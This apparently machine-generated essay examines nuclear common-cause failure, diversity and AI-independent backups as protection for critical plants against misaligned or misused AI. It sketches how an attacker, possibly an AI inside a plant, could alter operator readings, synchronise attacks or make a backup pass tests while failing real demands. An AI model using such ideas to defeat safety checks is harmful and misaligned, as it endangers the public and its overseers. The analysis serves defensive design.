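# Random and adversarial common-cause failure: how far nuclear diversity can protect critical plants from AI

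## How nuclear plants use backups, and why the idea is applied to AI

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more safety channels from one shared cause. Nuclear engineers have studied the problem since at least the 1970s, because a reactor relies on duplicated equipment to shut itself down, and duplicates can share a flaw. Their main remedy is a second way of shutting down that works differently from the first. A similar remedy has now been proposed against artificial intelligence. Every critical plant would have a backup that no AI can command, to keep the plant safe if an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended (misalignment) or if somebody turns one against the plant (misuse). Whether the remedy carries over depends on how it works inside a nuclear plant and which kinds of failure it has had to handle there.

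### One shutdown, from sensor to control rod

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, and control rods, which absorb neutrons, stop that reaction when they enter the core. In a pressurised water reactor, electric coils hold the rods up, so the rods fall under their own weight if the current is cut. This kind of emergency shutdown is called a trip. The protection system is the automatic equipment that triggers a trip. It also starts the pumps and opens the valves that limit the damage after an accident.

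The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual for Westinghouse-designed reactors, describes one trip from start to finish. Four sensors measure the pressure in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. Each sensor feeds its own circuit, which compares the reading with a fixed limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch (about 164 bar above atmospheric pressure). If the pressure exceeds that limit and one circuit reacts, its output drops to zero. This releases one relay in each of two logic cabinets, which opens a contact in each cabinet. The reactor keeps running because current still reaches the trip breakers through the other contacts. When a second circuit's output also drops to zero, the current stops, the coils that hold the two trip breakers closed lose power, and the breakers open. Both breakers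 are on the single line that feeds the rod drives, so opening either one drops every rod.

Almost every step in this chain is a loss of voltage, so a failed power supply tends to push the plant towards shutdown. The NRC considers loss of input power the most likely way for the protection system to fail.

The two-out-of-four vote balances the risk of missing an emergency against the risk of shutting down the reactor unnecessarily. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, having several sensors and trip channels lets technicians test the equipment while the plant runs and keeps one faulty sensor from shutting down a healthy reactor. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel independently misses a real emergency one time in a hundred. The vote fails only if at least three channels miss together, which has a probability of 4p³(1−p) + p⁴ with p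 = 0.01, or about four in a million. If each channel also independently raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, false trips would occur on about 4 per cent of occasions if any single channel could trip the reactor, but on only about 0.06 per cent with the vote.

This arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently. If a single cause disabled all four channels once in a thousand emergencies, that would be about 250 times as likely as three failing by chance, and adding a fifth or sixth sensor of the same make would not prevent it.

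### The manual switch and the diverse backup

Voting also cannot correct a fault in the breakers themselves, which act after the vote. Salem Unit 1, a reactor in New Jersey, had such a fault in February 1983. On the 22nd, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The investigation that followed concentrated on why the operator had done so, and nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. Three days later it failed again. This time the operator tripped the reactor after about 30 seconds according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), or 25 seconds according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), the form on which the plant reported the event. The NRC issued the bulletin on the day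 of the second failure, when it still could not tell which signal had stopped the reactor on the 22nd. The NRC's later *Issue 75* counts both days as automatic failures.

The manual switch worked because it sent a signal to both release devices on each breaker, while the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment. That attachment opens the breaker when it loses current, and the other device, the shunt coil, opens the breaker when it receives current. The undervoltage attachment had stuck in both breakers, which the NRC blamed on excessive wear from improper maintenance. After a breaker malfunctioned at another plant, Westinghouse had advised owners in 1974 to clean and lightly lubricate the attachment's linkage. Single breakers had since failed at several sites, including twice at Salem.

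So the switch worked because one small part was different. It still depended on the same two breakers, and would have failed if their main mechanism had jammed. The NRC later required plants of this type to send the automatic signal to the shunt coil too, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes the system with this improvement.

A newer Westinghouse design, the AP1000, goes much further. Its protection system runs on computers in four parallel divisions. The plant also has a diverse backup, a separate system of a different design that can perform the safety function if the protection system fails. According to the NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems*, the backup has its own architecture and hardware, and any software it uses differs from the protection system's. It drops the rods by shutting off the motor-generator sets, which power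 the rod drives, rather than by opening the trip breakers. It acts on a short list of measurements, such as a low water level in the steam generators or a high coolant temperature, and its limits are set so that it acts only after the protection system has failed to.

The operator has a third route, through wires that run from switches in the control room straight to the final equipment. These wires bypass both the protection system's computers and the backup's automatic logic. Engineers call this route hardwired, meaning that it uses fixed circuits or relays and no software.

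The acceptance tests for the built plant check these claims directly. For the automatic backup, the NRC calls for engineers to disconnect the protection system's power, feed in a test signal and confirm that the motor-generator breakers open. For the manual switches, the NRC has them disable the backup's signal processing too. These are good tests of whether the backup can work when the protection system has no power, but they don't test how it would perform when that system is running and sending wrong commands.

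### Redundancy, separation, diversity and defence in depth

Here, a channel means one complete path that can carry out a safety function, either from sensor to actuator or from display to operator's switch. At Salem, the display, the operator and the manual switch formed one such channel. Engineers often use the word only for one line of measurement, but the wider sense suits questions about attack better.

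Redundancy means having more channels than the function needs, such as four pressure sensors where two would do. Separation keeps the channels physically and electrically apart. In the NRC's example, the cables of the four measurement lines run in different trays and pass through the containment wall at different points, and each line has its own power source. A fire in one tray should therefore leave three lines working.

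Diversity means making channels differ in design, equipment or operating principle, so that one cause is less likely to disable them all. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) gives the example of emergency cooling pumps, some driven by electricity and some by steam, perhaps from different manufacturers. If the plant loses all electrical power, the steam-driven pumps may still work.

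Defence in depth uses successive layers of protection, all of which must fail before harm occurs. Wyman and Johnson, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe the classic set of barriers to radioactive material: metal cladding seals the fuel, a steel pressure vessel surrounds the core, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. These barriers are not fully independent. In the same account, the control system that starts emergency cooling supports all three, so one failure in it would weaken every barrier at once.

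People in the industry do conflate these ideas. The World Nuclear Association's *CORDEL Defence-in-Depth and Diversity* (2018) recommends dropping the phrase "defence-in-depth and diversity", and notes that designers could once satisfy a demand for diversity with identical equipment in separate rooms or divisions. This redundancy with separation protected reasonably well against fire or flood, but poorly against a mistake in the shared design. The arrival of software made that weakness hard to ignore, because software reproduces a mistake exactly in every copy.

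### Wear, design errors and deliberate acts

Random wear, such as a drifting sensor or a burned-out relay coil, is the easiest of the three to defend against. These failures mostly happen one at a time, at rates engineers can estimate from experience, and spare channels handle them well.

A design error is present in every copy of the equipment from the first day. Wyman and Johnson describe a case at Turkey Point, a plant in Florida, where redundant programmable controllers set the order in which safety equipment started on emergency power. Each controller ran tests on itself and was supposed to stop testing if a real demand came. A bug prevented this, and all of the controllers were testing themselves when a demand came. That demand was part of a separate test, so the failure caused no harm. Additional controllers running the same program would have failed in the same way.

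Salem falls between the two. Its breakers failed from ordinary wear, but they wore out together because they had the same mechanism and the same poor maintenance. Wyman and Johnson think the industry had some luck with such failures. Differences in manufacture, surroundings and use usually spread them out over months or years, so they look random and seldom strike every copy on the same day.

An attacker chooses what fails, when, and what else fails with it. Older plants relied on failures being spread out in time, which then happens only if the attacker wants it. Wyman and Johnson's open-ended list of causes includes faulty requirements, design flaws, manufacturing problems, installation faults, application errors and lapses in quality control, but nothing deliberate. That is reasonable in a paper about accidents, but it matters to anyone who wants to cite the nuclear experience as evidence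 about attackers.

### The argument borrowed for AI

Set out in steps, the case for copying nuclear practice runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems may come to run critical plants, to advise the people who run them, or to attack them.
2. Some of these systems may act against the plant's safety, through misalignment or misuse.
3. If a plant has a backup that can bring it to a safe state and that no AI can command, an AI can do only limited harm there.
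4. Nuclear plants have had such backups for decades, and the backups have worked when the main system failed.

The conclusion is that critical plants should have AI-independent control, meaning the ability to reach a safe state without relying on any AI system or anything an AI can alter.

The first two premises are only about what may happen, and how likely it is depends on what AI systems can do. The third is close to true by definition, provided that the plant has a safe state to go to. A reactor has one, with the rods in and the cooling running, but stopping a waterworks or a power grid may itself cause serious harm. The third premise also depends heavily on the word "command". An AI that cannot command the backup might still alter the reading an operator uses to decide when to turn to it, which is why the conclusion covers anything an AI can *alter*.

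The argument's weak point is the word "such" in the fourth premise. Nuclear plants have backups that a broken protection system is unlikely to disable, but it doesn't follow that a capable opponent cannot disable them, as the third premise requires. At Salem, the shunt coils worked because whatever had worn out the undervoltage attachments had not affected them. Someone who wanted to keep the reactor running and had access to the breakers would have had good reason to disable both.

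The main objection to applying the nuclear argument to AI is that the nuclear record concerns accidents, whereas an attacker could deliberately target the second channel as well. In the NRC's training manual, failure of the protection system accounts for only 6.3 per cent of the core-damage estimate at the Surry plant and 1.3 per cent at Sequoyah. If the system were certain to fail, the risk would be multiplied by 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah, a figure the manual calls the "risk achievement factor". The small percentages are reassuring as long as failure is rare, but the multipliers are the relevant figures if an attacker can cause the failure.

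The objection weakens the evidence for the fourth premise, but it doesn't show that diversity is useless against an attacker. Sabotaging a steam pump is different from sabotaging an electric one, and a hardwired switch has no software to corrupt. Some of the differences that engineers introduced to guard against their own mistakes may also hinder an attacker, though others may not.

Whether a backup still protects a plant against an attacker depends on the details. What do the main system and the backup have in common (suppliers, design tools, maintenance crews, sensors), and how much of it can one attacker influence? Does a second design double the attacker's work, or does it add a second set of flaws to choose from? Can false readings cause an operator or an automatic system to leave a working backup unused? A backup strong enough to stop a plant can also stop it when nothing is wrong,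 so can an attacker use it to do harm? And can anybody define independence in a way that an inspector could check, when the attacker may be an AI system already at work inside the plant and at its suppliers?

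## How common-cause failures are assessed

Voting between sensors does not protect against a fault that disables all of them at once. For pumps, valves and other equipment with a long record of failures, nuclear analysts use that record to estimate the chance of a common-cause failure. For digital protection systems, which have little failure data, the NRC has plant owners assume that a common-cause failure has occurred and show that the plant could handle it.

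### Estimating a shared cause from past failures

The statistical method belongs to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates a plant's risk by combining the probabilities and consequences of accident sequences. Its simplest form is the beta-factor model. An analyst starts with a channel's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the channel does not act when it is needed, and splits it into two parts. A fraction called beta (β) comes from causes that disable every similar channel together, and the rest comes from causes that affect one channel alone. If Q is the total probability, then:

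Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Suppose Q is 0.001, β is 0.05, and a plant has two identical channels, either of which can do the job. Each channel fails independently with a probability of 0.00095. The chance that both fail independently is 0.00095 squared, or about 0.0000009. The chance that a shared cause disables both is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, about 55 times as high.

Adding a third identical channel lowers the probability of total failure by less than 2 per cent, because it cuts the independent part to less than one in a billion but leaves the shared part at 0.00005. If the channels were fully independent, the third would make total failure a thousand times less likely.

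Adding a diverse backup helps far more, even if it is ten times less reliable than either of the original two channels. A backup that fails on one demand in a hundred cuts the chance that everything fails a hundredfold, to about 0.0000005. But multiplying the backup's failure probability by the probability that both channels fail is valid only if the shared cause does not also affect the backup.

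The beta-factor model has a shared cause disable either every channel or none, which is crude for groups of three or more. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, uses the alpha-factor model instead. Each alpha is the share of recorded failure events in which a given number of components failed together. Imagine 100 failure events in groups of three pumps, of which 95 involved one pump, three involved two pumps and two involved all three. The alphas are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. If any one pump is enough and technicians test the pumps at staggered times, the chance that the whole group fails is:

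(α₁Q)³ + 3/2 (α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

The first term covers three separate failures, the second covers one separate failure and a shared failure of the other two, and the third covers a shared failure of all three. When Q is 0.001, the total is about 0.00002, and the third term accounts for more than 99 per cent of it.

The real alphas come from plant experience. Plant owners send failure data to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Idaho National Laboratory reviews those data, along with the event reports that plants file with the NRC, and identifies the failures that shared a cause. For the current values, analysts made a starting estimate from events between 1997 and 2015, then updated it with events from 2006 to 2020. A review of the database found only 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, across all types of equipment. The NRC acknowledges that grouping unlike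 components can make the estimates too high or too low, and it planned to move in 2026 to separate starting estimates for pumps, valves, strainers, emergency diesel generators and everything else.

When one pump fails, engineers test its twin, and the twin usually works. Under the handbook, the NRC does not let its analysts count that passed test as evidence that the risk of a shared failure was lower, because the twin would usually pass even if the risk was high. In the two-channel example, finding one channel failed raises the chance that the other has failed from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20, but the second channel would still pass its test about 19 times out of 20.

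The method is less useful for failures that affect more than one kind of equipment. Analysts normally apply alphas only to components that do the same job within one system, because the laboratory sorts the data that way. In 1998, the packing that seals the pump shafts failed in two kinds of feedwater pump at Sequoyah, electric and steam-driven. Wyman and Johnson use much the same pairing to illustrate diversity. The NRC recommends against modelling such failures explicitly because the few recorded cases would produce very uncertain figures, but it accepts that leaving them out may understate the risk.

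Causes that are powerful but rare pose a similar difficulty. NRC-backed researchers have tried to calculate separate alphas for each type of cause. The NRC thinks these figures would understate the strength of a design flaw that could easily disable a whole group but has seldom done so. The categories of cause include accidental human action but not deliberate action.

### Assuming that the digital system fails

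These methods depend on counting failures, and there are few useful software failures to count. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital safety systems, notes that engineers cannot fully test most such systems or know all the ways they might fail. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that there is no consensus method for modelling the reliability of digital systems in nuclear plants. The NRC's second method, the diversity and defence-in-depth assessment, therefore starts by assuming that a common-cause failure has happened.

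The concern behind it predates digital control. In early 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, asked manufacturers to examine their designs systematically for what engineers then called common-mode failures. Its 1971 design criteria call for diversity in protection systems "to the extent practical". They also include a note, still in force, that some requirements remain undefined, including how to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements".

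Digital equipment renewed concern about common-cause failure. In 1993, the NRC's commissioners set a policy on such failures in digital systems, and in December 1994 the agency published a method for applying it, NUREG/CR-6303. The analyst postulates common-mode failures inside a digital protection system and identifies where the design needs more diversity or layers of defence. The commissioners approved the current policy in May 2023, and Revision 9 of the branch technical position, issued a year later, gives reviewers guidance on applying it.

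In Revision 9, "common-cause failure" always refers to a latent design defect in active hardware, software or software-based logic. The defect goes undetected during design and testing, and has no effect until some event, stress or plant condition triggers it in every copy. Failures of worn breakers, like those at Salem, fall outside this definition, though they are common-cause failures in the ordinary sense.

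The NRC also classes these failures as "beyond design-basis", its label for accidents that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. A plant owner may therefore analyse them with realistic assumptions about the plant's condition, rather than the deliberately pessimistic ones required for design-basis accidents.

The policy itself has four points:

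1. The applicant must assess the plant's diversity and defence in depth, and show that it has identified and addressed the weak points that a digital common-cause failure could exploit. The effort should match the importance of the system to risk.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated failure with realistic calculations, with a risk-informed approach based on probabilities, or with both.
3. The assessment must show that each failure is reasonably prevented, that the plant can withstand it, or that it matters little to the overall risk. If the failure is significant and other measures are not shown to be adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of dealing with it.
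4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and diverse from it, so that operators can start the most important safety functions themselves. An applicant may propose another arrangement if the plant is comparably safe.

The diverse means in the third point does not have to perform the same function as the main system or be automatic. An operator can use a switch if there is time to act. Equipment of a lower safety grade is also acceptable if it is good enough for the job. But the applicant has to document why the same failure is unlikely to affect the diverse means.

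In the realistic calculation for a plant like the AP1000, the analyst would assume that the water in the steam generators runs low and that all four divisions of the protection system fail together because they run the same program. The diverse backup would then have to shut down the reactor on its own. If operators should expect the event at some point in the plant's life, any radioactive release must not exceed 10 per cent of the applicable dose guideline values, and the reactor's cooling circuit must remain intact. For a more serious accident, the release may reach the full guideline values, but the cooling circuit and the containment must both remain intact. The analyst would repeat the calculation for each event in the plant's safety report.

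The risk-informed approach combines the two methods. The analyst adds the common-cause failure to the plant's probabilistic risk assessment and, in the simplest version, sets its probability to 1. If this raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million per year, the NRC treats the failure as not significant and accepts ordinary design and testing as sufficient defence.

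Suppose a certain pipe break happens once in 10,000 years and the diverse backup fails once in every 200 times it is needed. If the protection system is certain to fail, the frequency of core damage by this route is 1/10,000 × 1 × 1/200 per year, or once in two million years. That is below the limit, provided other accidents do not add too much to the total.

An applicant can also try to rule the failure out beforehand, either by building enough diversity into the digital system itself or by testing it exhaustively. Exhaustive testing means trying every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, so it is possible only for a very simple device.

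Bao and colleagues argue that assuming certain failure is too harsh, because it hides the safety gained by replacing old analogue equipment and may lead owners to pay for diversity against failures that barely affect the risk. They propose estimating the probability of each software failure instead, and these probabilities were low in their case study. The argument is persuasive for a plant owner with a limited budget, but without an agreed way to calculate such probabilities, a regulator has little to check them against. Assuming certain failure avoids this problem because the assessment then does not depend on how unlikely the failure is.

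### How much diversity is enough

Once an assessment finds that a plant needs a diverse means, the next step is to decide how different it must be. NUREG/CR-6303 proved hard to use for this. According to the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010), plant owners who followed the earlier method tended to fall back on human diversity, such as having different people do the design work, because nobody had written down which combinations of differences the regulator would accept.

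The 2010 report, prepared mainly by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was meant to fill that gap. Its researchers studied how nuclear plants in several countries, and industries such as aviation, rail and chemicals, had used diversity. They sorted the approaches into three families by technology, from most to least different. The first combines analogue and digital equipment. The second combines two digital technologies, such as a general-purpose microprocessor and a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic circuits engineers configure for a particular task. The third uses two designs within one technology, such as microprocessors from the Pentium and PowerPC families.

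The report also includes a method for scoring the diversity of a proposed system. A reviewer can use the scores to compare designs, and a regulator could set a pass mark. The NRC now says that the method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for accepting a design. A high score shows that two systems differ in many of the listed respects, but not how much less likely they are to fail together. Estimating that would require comparing the scores with the record of real systems.

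That comparison would be hard to make. In *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2015), Wood, Korsah and colleagues explain why no comprehensive measure of diversity yet existed, particularly for software. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on the 2010 report. Engineers had no definitive measures for key characteristics of digital systems and relied instead on careful development processes. No one had fully worked out which faults and triggers each kind of difference protects against. Without that knowledge, a score can include differences that are irrelevant to a given fault. For example, using different processors doesn't protect against a mistake in a specification that both systems follow.

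Uncertainty about what the regulator would accept has also caused delay and expense. Wood and colleagues describe a digital upgrade at a US plant where concern about common-cause failure delayed the licence considerably. The owner eventually had to add further diverse systems, which made the design more complex and expensive.

### The assumptions that remain

Nuclear engineers therefore account for channels failing together, rather than assuming that all channels fail independently. In the beta-factor calculation, the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk, and the digital assessment starts by assuming that every copy of the program fails together. However, nuclear practice does assume that the cause that disabled the main system won't also disable the diverse means, and that nobody chooses when the failure happens.

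The NRC does check the first assumption. When an applicant relies on diversity within a digital system, reviewers look for shared power supplies, memory and communications, and for shared engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both parts. Once the applicant has shown that the parts are diverse, the reviewer may assume that the unaffected ones "function as designed". This is reasonable for a latent defect, because a defect in one program does not exploit weaknesses in another. But the packing failures at Sequoyah show that even an accident can affect two diverse machines through a part they have in common.

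The assumption about timing is less visible, because the analysis does place the failure at a bad moment, in the middle of an accident. But it considers only one accident at a time, so an analysis that begins with a loss of outside power need not add a second accident. If the digital fault instead causes a spurious actuation, a safety action that nothing requires, the NRC treats this as the start of an event and does not combine it with another accident.

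The pipe-break calculation relies on the same assumption. It sets only the protection system's failure probability to its worst value. It still assumes that the pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and that the backup fails on one demand in 200, whether or not the protection system is down. Those figures are reasonable if a latent defect is the only thing wrong with the plant, but not if the person who disabled the protection system could also break the pipe or wait for a day when the backup was out of service.

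## What changes when an attacker chooses the failure

Two safety channels that are reliable on most days can still be vulnerable to the same conditions. For example, very cold weather might make both of a plant's emergency pumps hard to start. In ordinary operation, the plant would need both pumps on such a day only by bad luck, but an attacker could wait for the cold or interfere with the heating in the pump house. The heating would then be an adversarial common cause, a shared dependency that lets one attacker deliberately defeat several channels. Reliability engineers have a formula for the effect of shared bad conditions, which can also be used to estimate how much an attacker gains by choosing them.

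### The covariance term

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the formula to computer security. They considered two intrusion detectors, programs that watch for signs of an attack, and asked how likely both were to miss the next one. Call the attack x, and let P(x) be the chance that it comes next. The first detector misses it with probability θ₁(x) and the second with probability θ₂(x). Adding up over all possible attacks gives:

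P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ₁(x) θ₂(x) = Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the detectors' average chances of missing an attack. The last term, the covariance, measures how much the detectors tend to miss the same attacks. It is positive if they tend to miss the same ones and negative if each tends to catch those the other misses. Anyone who just multiplies the two averages assumes that the covariance is zero. In some experiments with separately written programs, it was far larger than the product.

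The same formula applies to safety equipment if x stands for the conditions in which it has to work. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail than it is on average. The covariance can be negative only if the two pumps are of different types. When it is negative, the pair is more reliable than it would be if the pumps failed independently.

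### The average and the worst case

An invented example shows how much it matters who chooses the conditions. A plant has two similar channels, either of which can shut it down. Each channel fails with a probability of 0.001 in 99 per cent of conditions and 0.1 in the other 1 per cent. Within any one condition, the channels fail independently.

Averaged over all conditions, each channel fails about twice in a thousand demands. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.000004 for both failing together. The correct figure for random conditions is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.1², or about 0.0001. That is 25 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the bad 1 per cent of conditions.

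An attacker who can pick the bad condition raises the probability that both channels fail to 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. That is about 100 times the figure for random conditions and 2,500 times the figure for independent channels. Neither channel has become less reliable; the attacker has changed only P(x), the weight on each condition. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control the mix of attacks, but only briefly, in a discussion of how to test detectors.

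The plant's owner could make the bad condition rarer, say by cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, or redesign the channels so that their weaknesses no longer coincide. The redesign would split the bad 1 per cent into two halves. In one half, the first channel fails with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.001, and in the other half these probabilities are reversed.

| Design | Product of the averages | Random conditions | Attacker picks the condition |
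|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels weak in the same 1% | 0.000004 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Both channels weak in the same 0.01% | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.01 |
| Each channel weak in a different 0.5% | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |

Both remedies cut the accident figure about fiftyfold. Making the condition rarer does nothing against an attacker who can cause it, but separating the weaknesses cuts that attacker's best result a hundredfold. An owner who compared only the averages would see no difference and might reasonably buy the cheaper remedy. Diversity still helps against an attacker, but the worst case is a better basis for judging it than the average.

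The rarity of a condition gives some protection if an attacker cannot cause it and has to wait for it. A condition that holds 0.01 per cent of the time is present for less than an hour a year, and an attacker might have trouble being ready for it. The relevant worst case therefore covers the conditions that an attacker can cause or can realistically wait for.

The figure of 0.01 may also be too low. It is based on the assumption that each channel still works nine times out of ten in the bad condition. That is plausible for pumps, but a program that mishandles a particular input will generally mishandle it every time. If both channels run programs that fail on the same input, an attacker who finds and supplies that input defeats both with certainty, however rarely it occurs in normal operation.

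Littlewood and Strigini use "tailored diversity" for the approach in the table's last row, where designers know what each channel is weak against and choose the other to cover it. They distinguish it from "forced diversity", in which designers make the channels different without knowing which threats each difference will stop. Forced diversity may make the channels weak under different conditions, but the owner cannot tell whether it has.

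Designers seldom know a channel's failure probability in every possible condition. Littlewood and Strigini suggest grouping attacks into types and estimating how likely each defence is to fail against each type. Within a type, the chance that both defences fail can be no higher than the failure probability of the better one, even if their failures aren't independent. In the separated design, the better channel fails with a probability of 0.001 in every condition, so the attacker cannot raise the chance of a joint failure above 0.001 by switching between conditions. However, a type is an average over many attacks. If a channel stops most attacks of one type but always fails against one variant, the attacker will use that variant. Narrower types reduce this problem, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend also splitting them by circumstances, such as heavy or light network traffic.

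Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, is more optimistic about applying safety methods to security. He argues that the techniques for handling accidental faults are close to those needed against malice, and that some only need to be applied more strictly. For instance, using processors from different suppliers protects against a design error in one of them, and would also protect against a flaw planted in one. This protection holds as long as the attacker has reached only one supplier.

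### Choosing the method and the moment

An attacker chooses a method as well as a condition, and the value of spare channels can depend entirely on the method. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. There were 13 of them, spread around the world and designed so that any one would be enough. Attacking all 13 would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one if the attacker had to destroy them physically or guess a separate, well-chosen password for each. But if they all shared a software flaw, breaking into all 13 would take little more work than breaking into one. And if corrupting one server could corrupt the whole set, the spares would only give the attacker more places to try.

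In a draft textbook chapter on computer security, Schneider (2007) concludes that running identical copies on separate machines improves tolerance of faults but not of attacks. Accidental failures on physically separate machines tend to be independent, but an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

The timing of an attack can matter as much as the method. In April 2025, hackers opened the floodgates of the dam at Lake Risevatnet in Norway, and about 7.2 million litres of water escaped over four hours before the operators regained control. The release caused no injuries or structural damage, largely because the river was well below its flood capacity. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and an earlier one at the Bowman Avenue Dam in New York State. Hackers got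 into that dam's control system in 2013 but couldn't have moved the gate remotely, because staff had disconnected it for maintenance. The timing was lucky in both cases, since more patient attackers could have waited for high water or for the maintenance to finish.

Timing also matters when an attack has several parts. Frempong-Kore and colleagues applied a hazard and operability study, a standard safety method, to the controls of a dam's spillway gate. Analysts using this method consider what could make each controlled quantity depart from its intended value. The team found 18 such deviations, each with its own accidental causes. When they repeated the exercise with an attacker in mind, they found that one person could combine several deviations to produce an outcome that the usual safeguards would not detect. Some of the protective barriers also looked independent but shared a network that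 a single attacker could compromise.

The covariance formula, as Littlewood and Strigini use it, treats the two channels as independent once the condition is fixed. A coordinated attack breaks that assumption because the same person strikes both. An analyst can repair the formula by counting the coordinated attack as a separate condition in which both channels are very likely to fail, but only if the analyst has anticipated the attack.

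*Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (Popov, 2017) examines how coordinated attacks affect a protection system with two different programs, either of which can act alone. In the model, a successful attack adds new inputs on which a program fails, and the owner counters by patching the software or restoring a clean copy. Synchronised attacks could make the system more than ten times less reliable than independent attacks on each program would.

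An example helps to explain why the effect is so large. Suppose attackers control each channel for ten days a year before the owner cleans it. If those days fall at random, both channels will be compromised together for about six and a half hours a year on average. If the attackers synchronise their work, they control both for the full ten days, more than 36 times as long. Regular cleaning usually restores one channel before the other fails at random, but it can't do so when attackers compromise both at once.

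### Learning from failed attempts

Wear aside, a pump that starts normally today is no closer to failing tomorrow, but an attacker who fails today may have learned something useful. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of an attacker who guesses passwords at random and never repeats a wrong guess. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. After 900 wrong guesses, the next has a 1 in 100 chance. The list of wrong guesses is valuable even before anyone has broken in, and the attacker could sell it. Attackers can also practise on similar equipment elsewhere, where the plant's owner won't see them.

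Attackers tend to try their most promising ideas first, so their later attempts may be less likely to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues thought this might roughly cancel out the tendency for success to become more likely with time, but they had no data to settle the question. Jonsson and Olovsson later collected data from intrusion experiments, and suggest in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that an attack has three phases: learning about the system, trying standard methods, and inventing new ones. They expected the chance of success to be small in the first and third phases. The attackers in these experiments were students, so the findings may have little relevance to a well-funded team that can spend years inventing new methods.

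For a plant owner, a long record without a successful attack is therefore weaker evidence of future safety than a long record without an accidental failure. Accidental demands on equipment tend to follow a fairly stable pattern, so past performance is some guide to the future. But attackers drop methods that have failed and look for others. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security never has the fixed pattern of use that reliability estimates depend on.

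### Hiding a disabled backup

A backup is idle most of the time, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the next test. If a backup develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average and technicians test it every month, a random fault will go undiscovered for about half a month on average, and the backup will be out of action about 0.4 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows the schedule can disable the backup just after a test and have nearly a month to attack before the next one.

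It would be worse if the attacker altered the backup so that it passed its tests but did not respond to a real demand. Its true chance of failure would then be close to 100 per cent, while the estimate from test records would still be 0.4 per cent. At Turkey Point, an accidental bug in the controllers' self-testing stopped them from responding to a demand, and a deliberate flaw could make equipment work only during tests.

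Once an attacker has secretly disabled the backup, separating the channels' weaknesses no longer helps. The attacker only has to wait for the condition in which the main channel is weak. The best result in the table's last row then rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, the same as for a plant with no backup. A visible failure would at least prompt someone to repair the backup or shut the plant down.

Littlewood and colleagues regard hidden, deliberately planted flaws as perhaps the hardest kind to model. The attacker does nearly all the work before the system goes into service, and triggering the flaw later may take almost no effort. The number of attempted break-ins during operation would therefore be a poor measure of the danger. The paper leaves such flaws out of its detailed analysis.

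### Can probability describe a deliberate act?

Some security specialists reject calculations like these altogether. They argue that attackers know what they are doing, so it makes no sense to treat their actions as random.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers once made the same mistake about software. Some people concluded that probability did not apply to software failures, because a program that fails on a certain input fails on it every time. But nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so the failures are still unpredictable to the people running the program. Likewise, attackers cause security failures deliberately, but the system's owner is uncertain about the attacker and can't predict when a failure will occur. The attacker is also uncertain about the system. On this view, a probability is how strongly someone believes something given what they know, so it can apply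 even to a one-off event.

This is a good answer to the claim that probability makes no sense here, but it leaves open where the numbers would come from. For common attacks, there is plenty of data. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. *New Army models predict number of cyberattacks that pierce company networks* (2017) reports that researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory used records from a company that defends other organisations' networks and found evidence that the number of successful intrusions can be predicted.

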